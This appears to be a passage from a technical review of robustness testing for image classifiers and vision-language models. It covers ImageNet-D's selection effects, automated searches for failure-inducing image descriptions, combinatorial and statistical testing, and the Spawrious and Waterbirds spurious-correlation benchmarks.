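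If so, the network in the table is a close relative of a surrogate, and this seems to have lowered its score only slightly. Its 10.22% lies between ResNet-34's 9.68% and ResNet-101's 12.64%. Judging by its ImageNet accuracy, it might otherwise have scored about 1.5 points higher, but unrelated networks vary by more than that. For example, Wide ResNet-50 is about as accurate as ResNet-152 on ImageNet but scores 9.25% on ImageNet-D, compared with ResNet-152's 14.40%.

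The penalty was much clearer for ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that fooled ResNet-50. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored only 2.17% on it, according to *Natural Adversarial Examples*. However, that filter was stricter because it used two ResNet-50s and removed a photograph if either network classified any of its ten crops correctly.

It is harder to judge whether selection lowers the scores of CLIP models more than those of other models. The three CLIP targets beat all the ordinary classifiers on ImageNet-D even though most of the surrogates were CLIP models, but they may also have scored much higher before selection. If CLIP ViT-B/16 scored about 90% on the whole pool, selection lowered its score by nearly 70 points, compared with 48 points for a classifier that fell from 60% to 12%.

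### Small differences near the bottom of the scale

The accuracies of the 17 ordinary classifiers span 15 points on ImageNet, from 56.9% to 72.1%, but only 7 points on ImageNet-D, from 7.4% to 14.4%. Because the ImageNet-D scores are all so low, the size of a model's drop depends mostly on its ImageNet accuracy. ViT-B/16 has the largest drop, 60.1 points, and ResNet-18 has one of the smallest, 48.8, even though ViT-B/16 is more accurate on both test sets.

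Phang and colleagues saw a similar narrowing. Most of their models scored between 80% and 90% on one set of questions, but after filtering with the strongest model, nearly all scored between 35% and 45%, barely above guessing. Small differences in the number of correct answers then changed the ranking considerably. ImageNet-D's size limits this problem, since a score of 10% on its 4,835 images has a standard error of about 0.4 points, but many of the classifiers tested on it are less than a point apart.

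Selection also removes many of the images that best distinguish between models. When Meding and colleagues discarded the photographs that nearly all models got right or nearly all got wrong, the models differed much more on the rest, and some pairs made almost independent mistakes. Keeping only shared failures does nearly the opposite, because it removes every image on which the surrogates disagreed.

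All four augmentation methods reduced errors on ImageNet-C but none improved accuracy on ImageNet-D, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C does not capture real robustness in this setting. The losses of about 1.5 points for stylised images and AugMix are probably more than chance, while the other two are small enough to be noise. But ImageNet-D contains only images that three CLIP models also got wrong. If ResNet-50 fails on a backpack in a wheat field and CLIP gets it right, that image never enters the set. An augmentation method could therefore correct thousands of such mistakes without changing its ImageNet-D score. Measuring accuracy on the whole pool of generated images would show whether it did.

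A set that is hard for today's models may also become easy suddenly. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted many models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ImageNet. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. On test sets that were not built from a model's mistakes, the gap from ImageNet accuracy was smaller at first but narrowed much more slowly as models improved.

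Taori and colleagues give a similar example from language. When Swag, a filtered test of common sense, appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%.

Accuracy on ImageNet-D may also start to rise steeply only for models stronger than the surrogates. If so, none of the 17 ordinary classifiers or three CLIP targets would have reached that point, because the surrogate ViT-L/14 scored higher than all of them on the ImageNet photographs. Their low scores on ImageNet-D would then be a poor guide to how a stronger classifier would do.

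### Finding rare failures cheaply

Despite these problems, selection finds mistakes efficiently. ViT-L/14 gets only about one in 24 of the images with changed backgrounds wrong, so a person checking the pool at random would mostly see images that the model recognises. The surrogates can search the whole pool automatically and leave only a few thousand images for people to check. ImageNet-A needed much more manual work because graduate students spent months picking suitable photographs. For dragonflies, they chose 80 from a shortlist of 1,452.

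The failures also carry over to models that had no part in the selection. Images seem to transfer better than text questions in this respect. *Natural Adversarial Examples* notes that questions chosen to fool BERT do not reliably fool even GPT-1, a weaker model. Photographs that fooled ResNet-50 reduced the accuracy of DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, to about 2%, and that of DeiT-base, a vision transformer, to 28.2%. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on typical photographs of the same classes. People scored about 90% on the selected photographs, so most of them are recognisable. On ImageNet-D, CLIP ViT-B/16 and all the ordinary classifiers got more than three-quarters of the images wrong.

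ImageNet-A's selection also limited repetition by allowing each kind of mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a lynx, at most 15 times in the shortlist. Zhang and colleagues describe no such limit for ImageNet-D, and a few classes supply a large share of its images. A class whose name CLIP misinterprets could therefore contribute many failures that have little to do with backgrounds or materials.

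A shared failure is most useful for suggesting a controlled test. After finding the bench that CLIP classifies as swimming trunks, a researcher could generate several hundred images of benches in swimming pools and several hundred of benches on lawns, then keep every image that does show a bench. The difference in accuracy between the two groups would estimate how much a swimming pool setting affects accuracy on benches in general.

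## Searching for the descriptions on which a classifier fails

A classifier may get a single image wrong by chance. A description such as "an orange minivan in a snowy forest" is more useful, because a researcher can generate any number of images from it and measure how often the classifier fails. ImageNet-D was built by collecting images that surrogate models get wrong, which does not give the failure rate for a description.

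There are far more possible descriptions than anyone can test. Researchers can use the classifier's mistakes to choose which ones to try, or list the relevant attributes and test combinations of them.

### Letting mistakes suggest the description

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, began without a list of attributes. They tested a ResNet-50 using Imagen, a text-to-image model, and Flamingo, a model that can caption images. The method has five steps:

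1. Generate many images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and measure how often the classifier fails. A mistake counts only if the classifier's top three answers include neither the correct class nor a close relative.
2. Sort the mistakes by the classifier's wrong answer, then cluster images with similar features.
3. Caption each cluster in a few short sentences, for example that the fly is on a yellow flower and the background is green.
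4. Generate new images from the caption and measure the failure rate again.
5. Shorten the caption by testing its sentences separately and dropping adjectives.

In symbols, the search looks for a description z of class y such that

P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y),

where f(x) is the classifier's answer for image x. The left side is the failure rate with the description and the right side is the rate with the plain prompt.

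The table shows the three cases that the team studied most closely.

| Class and wrong answer | Added words | This wrong answer, plain prompt | With added words | Any counted mistake, plain prompt | With added words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, called a bee | "it is on a flower" | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 0.48% | 4.11% |
| Crayfish, called a chainlink fence | "it is in a net" | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 0.93% | 6.31% |
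| Persian cat, called a snow leopard | "the background is green" | 0.00022% | 0.0032% | 0.11% | 0.64% |

The flower made the classifier about 500 times as likely to mistake a fly for a bee, but it still avoided that mistake on more than 99% of the images of flies on flowers. The team generated images until it had 20 examples of each mistake, which took about 1.4 million images of plain flies. Because each rate is based on only 20 mistakes, it is uncertain by roughly a fifth in either direction.

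Some of the errors may also come from Imagen. In a check of 2,000 images, 3.95% did not show the right class. If Imagen generates a net with no crayfish in it, the classifier's label of "chainlink fence" is reasonable.

The search can also miss descriptions that cause more failures than the ones it finds. For Persian cats, it found the green background, but the snow leopard mistake was five times as common, at 0.016%, when the team wrote its own caption about a cat walking in the snow. The search only captions mistakes that turn up among plain images, and Imagen probably rarely draws a Persian cat in snow unless the prompt includes snow.

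Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly and crayfish tests with another generator, DALL·E 2, using 30 images per prompt. Adding the flower raised the number of flies classified as bees from zero to nine, and adding the net raised the number of crayfish classified as fences from zero to four.

They then tried 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search, and the same mistakes rose from zero to two with the flower and from zero to four with the fence. This is weak evidence, because even if the flower made no difference, both mistakes would fall among the flower photographs about one time in four. If the fence made no difference, all four mistakes would fall among the fence photographs about one time in 18.

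A larger check tested five ResNet-50s on 36 more descriptions, with 100 photographs per query. The share of robins misclassified as hummingbirds rose from 1.1% to 10.3% when the query asked for flying robins. The expected mistake became more common for six of the 36 descriptions and never occurred for the other 30, with or without added words such as "flying". The team downloaded the photographs automatically, so some may not show what the query asked for.

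### Covering combinations of attributes

*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) defines an operational design domain for minivans, meaning the conditions under which a system has to work. The domain has five attributes: 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds. These combine into 18,720 descriptions, and testing them all at 16 images each would take about 300,000 images.

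Combinatorial testing reduces the number of descriptions to test by choosing them so that every pair of values, or every triple, appears together at least once. For example, three colours, three backgrounds and three viewpoints make 27 possible descriptions, but the nine in this table cover every pair. Each cell gives the viewpoint for that colour and background.

| | Snowy forest | Beach | City |
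|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | rear | front | side |
| **White** | front | side | rear |
| **Orange** | side | rear | front |

There are 27 pairs of values, and each description covers three of them, so nine is the smallest number of descriptions that can cover every pair. But the table has no rear view of an orange minivan in a snowy forest. If the classifier fails only when those three values occur together, this test will miss the failure.

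With three attributes, covering every triple of values means testing all 27 descriptions, but with more attributes it requires only a small share of them. The minivan domain needs at least 15 × 13 × 6 = 1,170 descriptions, because each combination of values from the three longest lists needs its own description. Metzen and colleagues covered every triple with 1,230 descriptions, or 6.6% of the total. This test set could still miss a failure that depends on four or five particular values.

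One search generated 16 images per description with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ranked the descriptions by the median probability that the classifier gave to a particular wrong class. The median changes little if a few of the images don't show the minivan that the description called for.

One of the top-ranked descriptions was "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". VGG16 classified 25% of the images generated from it as snowplows, and the newer ConvNeXt-B only 1%. ICCV Daily (2023) reports that ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on the same images was 99%. Because ConvNeXt-B classified so few of the images as snowplows, few can really have shown one.

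ViT-B/16 classified 300 of 1,000 such minivans as snowplows. Changing any one attribute of an ordinary minivan did not cause this error, so a test set that changes one attribute at a time would not reveal it. The team suggests that snowplows are more often orange and in snowy forests than minivans are, and that a rear view hides the plow that distinguishes them.

The team also found 16 matching photographs in LAION-5B, and each model mistook between six and eight of them for snowplows. ConvNeXt-B made the mistake on six, or 38%, compared with 1% of the generated images. Sixteen photographs are too few for a precise rate, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so testing on generated images may have underestimated this model's weakness. The team reports no comparable test on photographs of ordinary minivans, so it is unclear how much the orange paint and the snow contributed.

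To test whether the search can find a known fault, the team altered a CLIP classifier so that it tended to mistake one kind of car, such as a red van in a forest, for a truck. They did this for 20 of 100 combinations of colour, background and car type. With 16 images per description, the search ranked the planted combination at or near the top. The search worked much better with Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with two later versions, which tended to spread the car's colour into the background.

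Naming the attributes in the prompt also produces combinations that plain prompts almost never produce. Among 40,000 images generated from "An image of a car", at least one of the 100 combinations made up less than 0.01%, as judged by CLIP. When the prompts named each combination equally often, every combination made up at least 0.5%. However, a list of attributes would reveal that a classifier mistakes flies for bees when a flower is present only if someone had thought to include flowers.

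The generator may also ignore part of a description. Many of the "rear view" minivans appear from the side, and many images that should have people in the background have none. A description on which the classifier fails therefore identifies a group of generated images, and someone has to look at them to see what they have in common.

### Confirming a failure on fresh images

When a search tries over a thousand descriptions, some will look bad by chance. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of minivans wrong whatever the description, and the researcher flags any description with at least 4 mistakes in 16 images. The chance of flagging a particular description is

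P(4 or more mistakes) = 1 − Σ C(16, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95¹⁶⁻ᵏ = 0.0070,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 3. Across 1,230 descriptions, that makes about 8.6 false alarms, each with an apparent failure rate of 25% or more.

A stricter threshold would remove these false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm, say 5%, by the number of tests, which gives 0.00004 here. A description would then need at least 7 mistakes in 16 images to count as a failure. But a description with a true failure rate of 25% reaches 7 mistakes only 8% of the time, so the search would miss most of the real failures.

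Testing only the flagged descriptions on new images rules out false alarms with less computation. With a threshold of 4 mistakes in 16 images, the search flags 60% of the descriptions whose true failure rate is 25%. The researcher then generates 100 new images for each flagged description. A real failure should produce about 25 mistakes and a false alarm about 5, so the two are easy to tell apart. The new images also give a fairer estimate of the failure rate, because the description was flagged for its mistakes on the original 16.

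Both teams tested their descriptions on new images. Wiles and colleagues generated a fresh set from every caption, and for two captions they repeated the whole comparison ten times. In these repeats, the classifier mistook flies on flowers for bees 0.58% of the time and crayfish in nets for fences 2.09% of the time. These rates are close to the original ones, although mistakes were counted slightly differently. Metzen and colleagues used only 16 images per description in the search, so nearly all of the 1,000 minivan images they showed ViT-B/16 must have been new.

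Fresh images do not help if the generator makes the same error every time. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) demonstrates this with simple coloured shapes drawn by a program. In one version, changing the drawing style also changed the object's size. A statistical measure of each attribute's effect on the classifier's errors rose from 2.4 to 7.1 for style and fell from 11.4 to 3.6 for size, so the analysis wrongly attributed some of the effect of size to style. The analysis also treats attributes one at a time, and Sarkar notes that it can miss failures that depend on a combination, such as the snowplow mistake.

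### Automated searches in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods automate more of the search. *HiBug2* (2025) generates the attributes and their values automatically, noting that Metzen and colleagues relied on experts to choose the attributes.

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a short list of attributes and extends it automatically. The attributes form a tree, from broad ones such as "vehicle in front" to specific ones such as "blue". An image editor changes one attribute to make ten versions of each of 100 starting images. A vision-language model then compares the failing versions with the originals and names what changed, and the next round tests those changes separately.

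One system they tested was a driving model that should not accelerate when a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in its lane. In simulated scenes, it failed when the editor made that vehicle blue, green or teal, or turned it into a truck. Teal was not on the original list. A colour may be common among the failures only because the editor uses it often, so the separate test in the next round matters.

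Asking the editor for a general change of weather caused no failures in a model that finds large rocks in photographs from Mars, but asking for a dust storm did. A search that dropped every broad attribute that seemed harmless would have missed these failures. However, a dust storm can hide the rocks, and failing to find hidden rocks is not really an error.

Other methods search for difficult questions. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, leave the photographs unchanged and train one vision-language model to ask questions that another answers incorrectly. The reward is smaller for questions that resemble earlier successes, which makes the training less likely to focus on one weakness. People agreed with the automatic judge about whether an answer was wrong in only 75% of 1,200 cases. *FuzzingRL* (2026) also trains a model to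 find failures, but varies both the image and the question.

Varying both the image and the text makes it harder to tell which change caused a failure. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, October 2026) deals with this by testing four versions of each case: the original, one with only the image changed, one with only the text changed, and one with both changed. It reports a joint failure only if the model gets the first three right and the last one wrong. In one example, a model correctly called some doughnuts brown when only the shading changed slightly and when only the question was reworded, but answered "yellow" when both changed.

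VLTest alters photographs instead of searching through descriptions. It compresses a photograph into a grid of codes, swaps some common codes for others and rebuilds the image. Rebuilding alone changed a model's answer in 4% to 9% of cases, so all four versions use rebuilt images. A separate vision-language model first checks that the correct answer has stayed the same, then judges the response.

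This check confirmed only 81.7% of the apparent failures. The full set of checks rejected 22.5% of the candidate joint failures. On six combinations of model and task, VLTest found between 91 and 197 joint failures per 1,000 tests that changed both inputs. It found between 122 and 194 on two older commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those models can give different answers to the same question, so the team repeated every apparent failure five times and counted it only if at least three answers were wrong.

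Most joint failures did not need any special interaction between the image and the text. Let m be how strongly the model favours the correct answer over the wrong one it eventually gives. If the two changes simply add up,

m(both) = m(image changed) + m(text changed) − m(original).

For 16.5% of the joint failures with usable scores, this sum still favoured the correct answer, so the combination did more harm than the separate effects predict. In the other 83.5%, each change weakened the correct answer a little, and together they were enough to cause a mistake. The snowplow mistake could have happened the same way, with the colour, the snow and the viewpoint each making "minivan" slightly less likely.

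Failures found on computer-generated images may not occur in real scenes. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) checked this directly by recreating failing computer-rendered scenes in the real world, asking people whether each rendered scene and its real version showed the same situation, and testing the models again on the real versions.

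## Training and testing on generated images with a planted link between class and background

In the tests described so far, researchers generated test images for classifiers that were already trained. They could show that a classifier mistook orange minivans for snowplows, but they had to guess what in the training photographs had caused the mistake. Researchers who also generate the training images can plant the cause. For example, they can put nearly every dachshund on a mountain, train a classifier on those images, and test it on images of bulldogs on mountains. The training and test images come from the same generator, so the gap between photographs and generated images cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

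### Four breeds and six backgrounds

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to make *Spawrious*, a dataset of 152,064 images of four dog breeds (bulldog, corgi, dachshund and labrador) on six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). A captioning model helped remove images with no visible dog. The prompts also varied the fur colour, pose and time of day, so a corgi may be black, brown or white. The team chose dog breeds because they are hard to tell apart, which makes a classifier more likely to rely on the background.

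In a one-to-one correlation, each breed has its own background. If breed cᵢ goes with background sᵢ, then for every i

corr > 0 in training and < 0 in the test.

Here corr is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no facts, each coded as 1 or 0. A mountain background makes the class "dachshund" more likely in training and less likely in the test.

The table shows the split that Lynch and colleagues call O2O-Hard. It has two training sets, called environments, in which the link differs in strength. Some training methods can use this difference as a hint that the link is unreliable.

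| Breed | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 97% jungle, 3% beach | 87% jungle, 13% beach | Mountain |
| Dachshund | 97% mountain, 3% beach | 87% mountain, 13% beach | Snow |
| Labrador | 97% snow, 3% beach | 87% snow, 13% beach | Desert |
| Corgi | 97% desert, 3% beach | 87% desert, 13% beach | Jungle |

If the two environments are equally large, a classifier that uses only the background would reach 94% accuracy on the training images. The background identifies the breed in 92% of them, and the classifier has to guess on the other 8%, which show a beach (92 + 8/4 = 94). Its test accuracy would be 0%, because every test background was paired with a different breed in training.

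Real classifiers fall between these extremes. On new images with the link intact, every training method the team tried reached 98–99%, which is higher than a classifier could score using the background alone. On the O2O-Hard test, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 71.3%. It must have used the dog's appearance much of the time, but its accuracy still fell by about 27 points.

The pattern of mistakes suggests that the backgrounds caused them. The classifier misclassified bulldogs on mountains as dachshunds, and its most common error was to label dachshunds as labradors. The test dachshunds stand in snow, as most of the labradors did in training. Difficulty with unfamiliar scenes alone would not explain why the wrong answers matched the backgrounds.

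A further control, testing on images of bulldogs on dirt, could measure how much of the drop comes from the planted link. O2O-Hard never uses the dirt background, so it would be unfamiliar but not linked to another breed. Any additional mistakes on mountains compared with dirt would then be due to the link. Lynch and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Another option is to change the background behind the same dog. Spawrious does not come with separate layers for the dog and the background, so *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses one model to find the dog, another to outline it and a third to fill in the scenery. The dog keeps its pixels, size and pose, while the new background comes from a picture chosen without regard to breed. The paper then checks the new background for leftover pieces of the dog that used to be in that picture. This allows a paired test of the planted link, like those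 on edited photographs.

### When groups of breeds share backgrounds

In a many-to-many correlation, the link is between a group of breeds and a group of backgrounds. In the M2M-Hard split, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches in one training environment and in snow in the other. Labradors and corgis appear on mountains and then in the desert. For the test, the two groups of breeds exchange backgrounds. In symbols, if C₁ is one group of breeds and S₁ is the group of backgrounds that goes with it,

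corr(background is in S₁, breed is in C₁) = 1 in training and −1 in the test.

The background now narrows the answer to two breeds, and the classifier has to tell them apart by the dog's appearance. A classifier that works this way gets every training image right and every test image wrong.

Unlike the one-to-one splits, these splits have no training images that break the link between breed and background. O2O-Hard, for example, includes a few beach pictures of every breed, and the background does not help identify the breed in those. Comparing the training environments in M2M-Hard does not fully expose the link either. In both environments, half the images show a beach or snow, and all the dogs in those images are bulldogs or dachshunds, so "beach or snow" looks like a perfectly stable clue.

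### Six ways to train the same network

Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each of six splits, three of each type. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Training method | How it works | Average of six splits | M2M-Medium | M2M-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Minimises the average error over all images | 70.16 | 53.05 | 58.70 |
| GroupDRO | Minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst | 72.56 | 61.01 | 60.86 |
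| IRM | Looks for features that the same final layer can use best in every environment | 71.94 | 67.82 | 60.93 |
| CORAL | Penalises differences between environments in the features' averages and covariances | 77.46 | 65.18 | 67.97 |
| CausIRL | Penalises a distance between mixtures of features from different environments | 77.20 | 63.15 | 68.93 |
| MMD-AAE | Matches the whole distribution of features, with the help of a network that reconstructs them | 70.20 | 59.43 | 54.39 |

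CORAL gained 7.3 points over ordinary training on average, but no method reached 70% on M2M-Hard. The ranking of the methods also depended on the network. With the smaller ResNet-18, MMD-AAE was the best of the six at 71.93%, nearly 9 points ahead of ordinary training. With ResNet-50, MMD-AAE and ordinary training were level. A vision transformer with ordinary training averaged 59.4%, below both ResNets.

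Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by trying 20 random combinations of breeds and backgrounds for each type of correlation and measuring how well an ordinarily trained classifier did. They offer no theory of why one split is harder than another. Ordinary training therefore scores low on the hard splits partly because they were selected that way, which also explains some of the other methods' lead there. The order of difficulty also depends on the network. M2M-Hard was harder than M2M-Medium for ResNet-18, but the table shows the reverse for ResNet-50.

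### Ordinary training catches up

Three years later, the special methods had lost most of their advantage. In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on two of the splits. On M2M-Hard, ordinary training reached 77.4%, nearly 19 points more than in 2023, and CORAL reached 76.7%. On O2O-Easy, CORAL's lead over ordinary training shrank from 12.2 points to 2.1. The team started from improved ImageNet weights, which may explain much of the change, although it also tuned the networks and chose when to stop training differently.

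The starting weights can matter more than the training method. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) compares several pre-trained models on a one-to-one split, which pairs each dog breed with one background, with bulldogs in forests, corgis in deserts, dachshunds on mountains and labradors in snow. DINO-v2 reached 81% accuracy on the test images and MoCo-v3 only 37%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Both models learned from unlabeled images, and their gap was far smaller on standard datasets.

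Medina and colleagues' own method, eX2L, trains one network to name the breed and another to name the background. For each network, Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the regions that contribute most to the answer, and training penalises overlap between the two heatmaps. This discourages the breed network from using the parts of the picture that reveal the background. eX2L scored 82.2% (±3.9 points) on M2M-Hard. The team reports a lead of 5.5 points over DANN, a method that makes features look alike across environments. The lead over ordinary training is 4.9 points.

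The classifiers did worse on some pairs of class and background than their average accuracy suggests. On M2M-Hard, worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any such pair, was 54.9% with ordinary training and 66.3% with eX2L. Even with eX2L, which had the best result, the classifier was wrong about a third of the time on at least one pair.

### Do the same methods win on photographs?

The usual photographic counterpart is Waterbirds, made by pasting photographed birds onto photographed backgrounds. In the training set, about 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Medina and colleagues tested the same methods on a version whose group proportions they had changed. The table shows accuracy in percent.

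| Training method | M2M-Hard, average | M2M-Hard, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.4 | 54.9 | 62.9 | 23.7 |
| IRM | 64.7 | 35.2 | 89.2 | 84.4 |
| CORAL | 76.7 | 53.7 | 90.0 | 85.4 |
| DANN | 76.8 | 55.4 | 90.7 | 85.4 |

IRM raised worst-group accuracy by about 61 points on Waterbirds and lowered it by about 20 on M2M-Hard. CORAL and DANN had a large effect on Waterbirds and almost none on M2M-Hard. Only eX2L was ahead on both, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 87.5%.

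Some of the Waterbirds gains may have little to do with the methods. Ordinary training drew images at random, while IRM, CORAL and DANN drew equally from each environment. The result for ordinary training also varied by about 21 points either way.

Waterbirds also contains exceptions, such as a duck in a wood, while M2M-Hard has none. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) measured how much these exceptions matter by training classifiers on the original Waterbirds set, which has 240 exceptions among 4,795 training images, and on the same set with the exceptions removed.

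| Training method | Worst group, with exceptions | Worst group, without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| CORAL | 78.4 | 22.0 |
| GroupDRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 15.1 |

DFR retrains only the last layer, on data with equal numbers from each group. It was the best of these four methods when the data included exceptions to the link between class and background. Without exceptions, it had nothing to balance and did worst, and all three special methods did worse than ordinary training. Success on Waterbirds is therefore a poor guide to how a method will do on a many-to-many split, even ignoring the difference between photographs and generated images.

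Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, creates the missing exceptions by pasting objects onto backgrounds from other classes. A small network learns from a few hundred labelled images to separate each object from its surroundings, and software fills the hole left in the background. The method reached a worst-group accuracy of about 92% on Waterbirds, even with no exceptions in the original training data. The team reports that it also consistently beat earlier methods on its other tasks, which included Spawrious and a new set of four kinds of vehicle in four settings. The method suits these sets unusually well because the planted clue lies entirely in the background, where software can remove it, but it would not help with a link between a class and a material.

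Method rankings also differ between photographic sets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs grouped by setting.

### D3S and images that break a link

Spawrious has only four classes. *Invariant Learning via Diffusion Dreamed Distribution Shifts* (2022) introduced D3S, which has 120,000 images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes on ten backgrounds. To make each image, the team pasted a picture of the object onto a background template and gave the result to Stable Diffusion as a guide, along with a prompt. The guide gives some control over the object's position and appearance that a prompt alone does not. People checked the labels of 17,866 images, and existing classifiers lost about 10 to 15 points on them. The classifiers were trained on photographs,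 so the drop includes the effect of switching from photographs to generated images.

D3S also allows an experiment with a planted link, in which the class completely determines the background in training and the link is broken in the test. The shortcut is weak because there are so many classes and only ten backgrounds. If the classes are spread evenly, a background narrows the answer to about 100 classes, and the classifier still has to recognise the object. The link is therefore closer to a many-to-many correlation than to a one-to-one correlation.

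The team also used D3S to train classifiers to ignore backgrounds. The benefit carried over only weakly to the Backgrounds Challenge, Xiao and colleagues' test on photographs with swapped backgrounds.

Other work has had more success using generated images to weaken a link in photographs. In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to edit training photographs or make new ones, with prompts chosen to break the link, and added the results to the original training data. They measured how much models relied on backgrounds, using ImageNet-9; on texture, using images like the cat with elephant skin; and on gender when naming hair colour in celebrity photographs. Overall, the generated images helped more than earlier ways of altering training data. In several cases, though, pictures retrieved from Stable Diffusion's own training data did about as well,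 so the benefit may come from the added variety rather than from generation itself.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Experiments with a planted link give good evidence that a network can learn a particular shortcut, because the researcher creates the link in the training images and reverses it in the test images. Many other robustness tests give weaker evidence of this. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, found that most popular test sets do not change spurious correlations in a way that hurts the models that rely on them.

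But the training data in Spawrious encourages the shortcut much more strongly than ordinary photographs would. Few real collections show 97% of dachshunds on mountains, so results on Spawrious don't show how often models in everyday use depend on the background. *SpurLens* (2025) makes this distinction for Waterbirds, which was designed for training a model on a strong link and testing it on a weaker one. To find out what an existing model has learned on its own, researchers have to test it without that training.

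Roder and Schweighofer tested three existing models on Waterbirds. CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%, and SAM 3, a model for outlining objects in pictures, had 38.0%. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, had 70.6%, even though it was prompted to ignore the background. The low scores of CLIP and SAM 3 may be due to the category names rather than the backgrounds, since "landbird" is not an everyday word. Across all the images, CLIP was right on only 60.0% and SAM 3 on 64.1%, when guessing between two answers gives 50%. *SpurLens* adds that vision-language models may have trouble with the pasted pictures themselves.

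CLIP does much better on Spawrious. According to *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024), it classified 85.8% of the test images correctly, apparently without training on the set. Accuracy rose to 89.9% when CLIP classified the dog and the background separately and the results were combined. Part of this 4-point gain may come from cropping the picture to the dog, which makes the dog larger as well as removing the background.

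## Vision-language models on generated textures, materials, backgrounds and styles

CLIP can only pick the class name that best fits a picture. A vision-language model generates free text, so it could correctly describe the bench in the swimming pool as "a wooden seat".

A vision-language model has three main parts. An image encoder, often taken from CLIP, turns the picture into a series of vectors. A small connecting network converts these into a form that a language model can process alongside the question, and the language model generates the answer. If the model answers a question about a leather backpack incorrectly, the cause may be the encoder, the language model or the wording of the question.

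### Turning a written answer into a score

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested vision-language models on images from Geirhos and colleagues that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They scored the answers in two ways. In the first, the model received a list of 16 classes and had to reply with a letter. Some models wrote "H. cat." or a whole sentence instead, so software searched the reply for a letter or class name and counted the answer as wrong if it found neither.

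In the second, the model briefly described the picture. Another model turned the description and each class name into vectors, and the class name whose vector was closest to the description's counted as the answer.

When either the shape or the texture counted as correct, models averaged 78.9% with the list and 71.0% with descriptions. The team attributes the lower score to descriptions that were too general to name any class. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave such descriptions for 60.4% of the images and refused about a tenth of the list questions. Both the general descriptions and the refusals count as errors, even if the model recognised the object.

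### Two options for each ImageNet-D image

For ImageNet-D, Zhang and colleagues avoided most of these problems by offering only two names. They asked "What is the main object in this image?" and listed the true class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated highest, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The table shows accuracy percentages from Zhang and colleagues. The models all date from 2023 or early 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them.

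| Model | ImageNet | Backgrounds | Textures | Materials | All of ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 71.81 | 72.48 | 72.50 | 71.96 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 52.89 | 40.53 | 36.28 | 49.65 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.08 | 73.31 | 67.27 | 67.08 | 71.95 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 13B | 86.83 | 75.91 | 64.56 | 60.39 | 72.90 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | 85.83 | 68.77 | 46.67 | 54.11 | 64.76 |

MiniGPT-4 dropped 17 points, compared with 49 to 60 for ordinary classifiers. But it was only 39 points above guessing on ImageNet, so the smaller drop still removed 43% of that margin.

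The LLaVA-NeXT version with a 34-billion-parameter language model scored 64.76%, worse than its predecessor, LLaVA-1.5, but the 13-billion-parameter version did slightly better than LLaVA-1.5. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that LLaVA-NeXT does worse than LLaVA-1.5 therefore applies only to the larger version.

### How a score can fall below chance

LLaVA scored 36.28% on materials, below the 50% expected from guessing. With 573 images, the standard error is about 2 points, which is too small for chance to explain the gap.

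The wrong option probably explains this. It is the wrong class that ViT-L/14 rated highest, and because ImageNet-D contains only images that ViT-L/14 misclassified, it is always that model's top answer. A model that processes images similarly will tend to choose the same wrong answers.

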